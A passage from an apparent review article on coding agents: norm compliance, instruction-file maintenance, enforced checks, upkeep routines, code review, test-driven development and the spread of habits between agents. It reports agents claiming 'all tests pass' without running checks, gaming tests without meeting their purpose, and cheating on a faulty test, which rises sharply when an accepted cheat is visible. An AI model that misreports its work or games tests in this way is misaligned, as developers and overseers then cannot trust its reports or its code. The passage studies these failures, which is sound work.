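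*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that works out a project's norms from its repository and gives them to the agent in writing. On 121 tasks, it improved compliance by 7% to 11% compared with agents without written norms, depending on the model. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would raise a compliance rate from 50% to 55%.

Agents seem to find it harder to hold back than to take an extra step. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI. Some agents followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing AI use or verifying the work, but none followed a rule to refuse the task or hand it over to a person. The agents opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also reports that some agents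 wrote "all tests pass" without having run a matching check. Reminders increased disclosure for three of the four agents but never led an agent to hand over a task. Some safety conventions also require restraint, such as leaving in place the two-second wait before each message to the bank's server. But refusing a whole task is a much bigger step than leaving a line of code alone, so agents may do better with these conventions.

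### Instructions need upkeep too

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers maintain instruction files through frequent small additions. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) count more than 10,000 commits to the same collection of files, or over four per file. They plan to study whether different kinds of changes are associated with better code, but have not yet published results. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite another sample, of 169 commits, in which 78 added instructions and only 23 removed any.

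If developers rarely remove instructions, some will go out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Xu and Wu) reports that two agents followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices where it conflicted with the code. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%, but this helps only when the code is right. If someone has deleted the currency check and the file still requires it, an agent that follows the code will leave the check out.

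### Checks that an agent cannot skip

A project can also enforce its conventions in three main ways. It can forbid agents to edit existing tests, so an agent that deletes the currency check can't also delete its test. It can block a merge until static analysis finds no violations. And it can roll back any change that fails, so the next session starts from the last version that worked.

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compared enforcement with written instructions alone. ContextCov converts the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks. Some examine the code and others stop forbidden commands before they run. When the agent breaks a rule, it sees which one and where, and it has up to five rounds to correct its work. Sharma tried this on 300 tasks from 12 projects, and also tried having an AI critic compare each patch with the file:

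| | Instruction file only | File and AI critic | File and automatic checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final patches with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Median time per task | 185 seconds | 379 seconds | 240 seconds |

The automatic checks raised compliance by 21 points and added about a minute, and the agent solved slightly more tasks. The critic took longer and made compliance worse, perhaps because each round of criticism led to new changes that broke other rules. But the comparison favours the checks, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to score the result. When people reviewed a sample of the violations that the checks reported in existing code, they judged about 17% to be false alarms. A language model wrote the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings.

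Someone still has to turn a convention into a check to enforce it, and agents can pass the check without achieving its purpose, as with the empty string in CCMenu. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite *Building to the Test*, an experiment in which agents that received feedback from tests left a required library unused or absent in 7 of 12 runs.

### Clean-up, review or repair after each feature

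In December 2026, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin reported an experiment that tested whether a regular pause for upkeep helps. Agents built a small Python program for managing cases, with rules about consent, permissions and record-keeping. They added ten features, each in a new session, and 127 hidden tests measured the result. The agents then received an unannounced request to give users access by region and require a manager's approval to pass a case between regions.

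Three models (GPT 6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) each ran five routines 21 times, for 315 runs in total. In one routine, the agent added features with no follow-up, and in another it did the same in longer sessions. In the other three, a second session followed each feature. The agent used that session to clean up the code and add tests in one routine, to review the code without editing it in another, and to repair anything that broke earlier written requirements in the third.

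| Routine | Average share of hidden tests passed | Runs that passed all 127 | Runs that completed the surprise change | Cost compared with no follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No follow-up | 96.74% | 23 of 63 | 46 of 63 | 1 |
| Longer sessions | 96.96% | 24 of 63 | 46 of 63 | about 1 |
| Clean-up | 98.15% | 33 of 63 | 46 of 63 | 1.8 to 2.3 times |
| Review | 97.49% | 36 of 63 | 54 of 63 | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
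| Repair | 98.19% | 38 of 63 | 51 of 63 | 1.9 to 2.1 times |

The table adds up the results for the three models. One clean-up run and one review run had an unknown result on the surprise change. The costs include only runs with complete billing.

Only one of the 315 runs, a Gemini run with repair sessions, ended with an open regression. Clean-up improved the code's structure. None of the 63 final programs from runs with clean-up had a function with more than ten independent paths, and static analysis warnings in Claude's code fell by about 92%. But clean-up raised the share of required behaviour that worked by only 1.19 percentage points (95% range 0.10 to 2.22) compared with longer sessions that had the same time and credit limits. Nearly all of this gain came from GPT completing the ninth feature more often. Clean-up added about $0.60 to $1.40 to the cost of each run.

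The researchers had set ten points as the smallest gain worth having, but the longer sessions already averaged nearly 97%, so no routine could have raised that average by more than about three points. A harder task might still show a larger benefit. The surprise change was the experiment's closest test of whether tidy code is easier to extend, and the clean-up runs did no better on it than runs without follow-up.

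Protecting tests also had a drawback, which appeared with the ninth feature, a priority ranking. In many GPT runs, an earlier agent had written a test requiring restricted views to reject every method outside a fixed list. The ranking needed a new method, but later agents were not allowed to edit the test. Without follow-up sessions, GPT delivered all ten features in only 5 of 21 runs. Protecting a test also protects any mistakes in it, so a project needs a way to correct them. The repair routine let an agent do this when it could point to a written requirement that contradicted the test.

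The surprise change exposed the permission fault described earlier, in which a read-only view blocks one way of changing data but allows another. In many Gemini runs, the views allowed the new methods that the change had added. Gemini completed the change in 16 of 21 runs with reviews and only 8 of 21 with clean-up. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, a difference this large could be chance (p = 0.22). But the runs show that code can be tidy by every measure the clean-up used and still have a permission fault.

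It's hard to say what kept regressions so rare. Every routine used rollback and protected accepted tests, so the cause could be these rules or the models. Rollback also lowers the count, because a change that breaks something and gets discarded is not an open regression. Agents broke existing behaviour far more often in SWE-CI, where they could not run the tests themselves, but the projects and models were also different. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin used one small task, and agents had written the whole program. The risk seems greatest when a program has old protections whose reasons everybody has forgotten, and this program had none.

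### Review by people and by agents

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the arguments in 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, then builds a theory of how agents affect review. Some writers see review as the new bottleneck, some want to leave it to AI, and others fear that developers who stop reviewing will lose their understanding of the software. The theory's main claim is that the effect of AI depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises reviews. The articles and threads are opinions, often from early adopters and vendors, and the researchers offer the theory as hypotheses to test.

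They also found that the share of agents' merged public pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as the share for people's pull requests. At the company described earlier, human review instead became less common as AI use grew. However, the developer who had run the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

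That developer may be too ready to agree with the agent. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite an Anthropic study in which 50 analysts used an agent with a randomly assigned preference on each of four choices. The analysts' decisions matched the agent's preference 86% of the time. Anthropic deliberately made the preferences strong, and the task was an analysis of farming, so the rate for code review could be very different.

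None of these studies measured how many missing protections human reviewers notice. AI reviewers' results depend on what they have to find. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 solutions that cheated on a test. Sharma's critic, which compared whole patches with a long list of rules, did more harm than good. A cheat is visible in the code, but to notice a missing currency check, a reviewer has to think of a payment record without a currency.

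### Writing the tests first

Some developers tell agents to use test-driven development (TDD), in which a programmer writes a test that fails, adds just enough code to pass it, tidies up and repeats. The method helps people by making them decide what the code should do before they know how it will work. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial of whether the method helps an agent working alone.

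Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for three tasks with and without test-driven development, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them without knowing which were which. Opus usually preferred the programs written without the method. The trial also used mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small faults and counts how many the tests catch. On the medium-sized task, the tests caught 77% to 90% of the faults with test-driven development and 84% to 90% without it. The method used roughly three to eight and a half times as many tokens, although many of these were cheaper tokens for text the model had already read.

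In one round, both test-driven programs crashed on malformed input instead of reporting a proper error. According to Opus's review of the session logs, agents working without the method planned the whole design first, including unusual cases. The test-driven agents handled one requirement at a time and never built behaviour they hadn't thought to test. The trial had only a handful of runs on small new programs, and an AI model judged the quality, so it is weak evidence that test-driven development does harm. But it gives little reason to pay several times as much for the method. Mutation testing seems a better use of the money, since it measures whether the tests would catch a fault, regardless of whether the agent wrote them before or after the code.

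### Habits that spread between agents

Agents often work on code that other agents have written, and they may copy what they find in it. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. In some experiments, agents could also see their teammates' solutions and whether the system had accepted them.

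| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing from teammates | 7% |
| Only honest solutions | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from three different experiments with the same model. Rejecting a cheat clearly reduced cheating compared with accepting it, but a third of the agents that saw a rejected cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label works as permission, and that the cheat itself shows the agent how to pass a test it otherwise can't pass. The agent can still see that method when the cheat is rejected, even though it no longer has permission to use it.

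Warnings worked better when they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the solution, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

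Vaid names code repositories as one channel through which violations could spread, but did not test dropped conventions. An agent that sees ten functions hiding their errors might reasonably conclude that hiding errors is the project's convention, especially if no instruction forbids it. Merging code is a strong form of acceptance, and if agents treat it that way, a missing check that gets past one reviewer could become the pattern for the next twenty functions. However, agents in these experiments had an unusually strong reason to copy, since honest work could not pass. An agent writing ordinary code can usually pass its tests while reporting errors properly.

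Rejection may also work better in a repository than it did in the experiments. Code from a rejected pull request stays out of the project's main version, so later agents won't see it unless they search old pull requests. Good habits might spread the same way bad ones do. If so, reviewers should be especially strict about the first few examples of any new kind of code, because later agents are likely to imitate them.

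### Rewarding what happens later

Developers could also give agents the incentive they lack by training them on the fate of their code. One agent would complete a task, and a second would then attempt a later change on top of the result. The first agent's reward would be

reward = success on its own task + λ × success of the later change

where λ is the weight given to the later change, much like the share of later costs in the earlier model. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain already run agents through sequences like this, but only to evaluate them.

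The reward would be noisy. In both experiments, building on agents' code reduced later success by about 5.5 percentage points on average. If the later agent succeeds around 40% of the time, reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 1,200 attempts from each of two starting points. Training can average over many tasks, so it doesn't need to measure each one that precisely, but each later attempt takes about as much compute as an ordinary task. The reward would also depend on the choice of later changes, since it would favour keeping the currency check only if one of them involved a record without a currency.

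A cheaper option is to apply the same idea to the agent's instructions without changing the model. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin describe SkillOpt, a method that proposes edits to an agent's written procedures and keeps only those that raise its score on a separate set of tasks. If those tasks included later changes to the agent's own earlier code, SkillOpt would keep instructions that make such changes succeed and reject edits that only add words.
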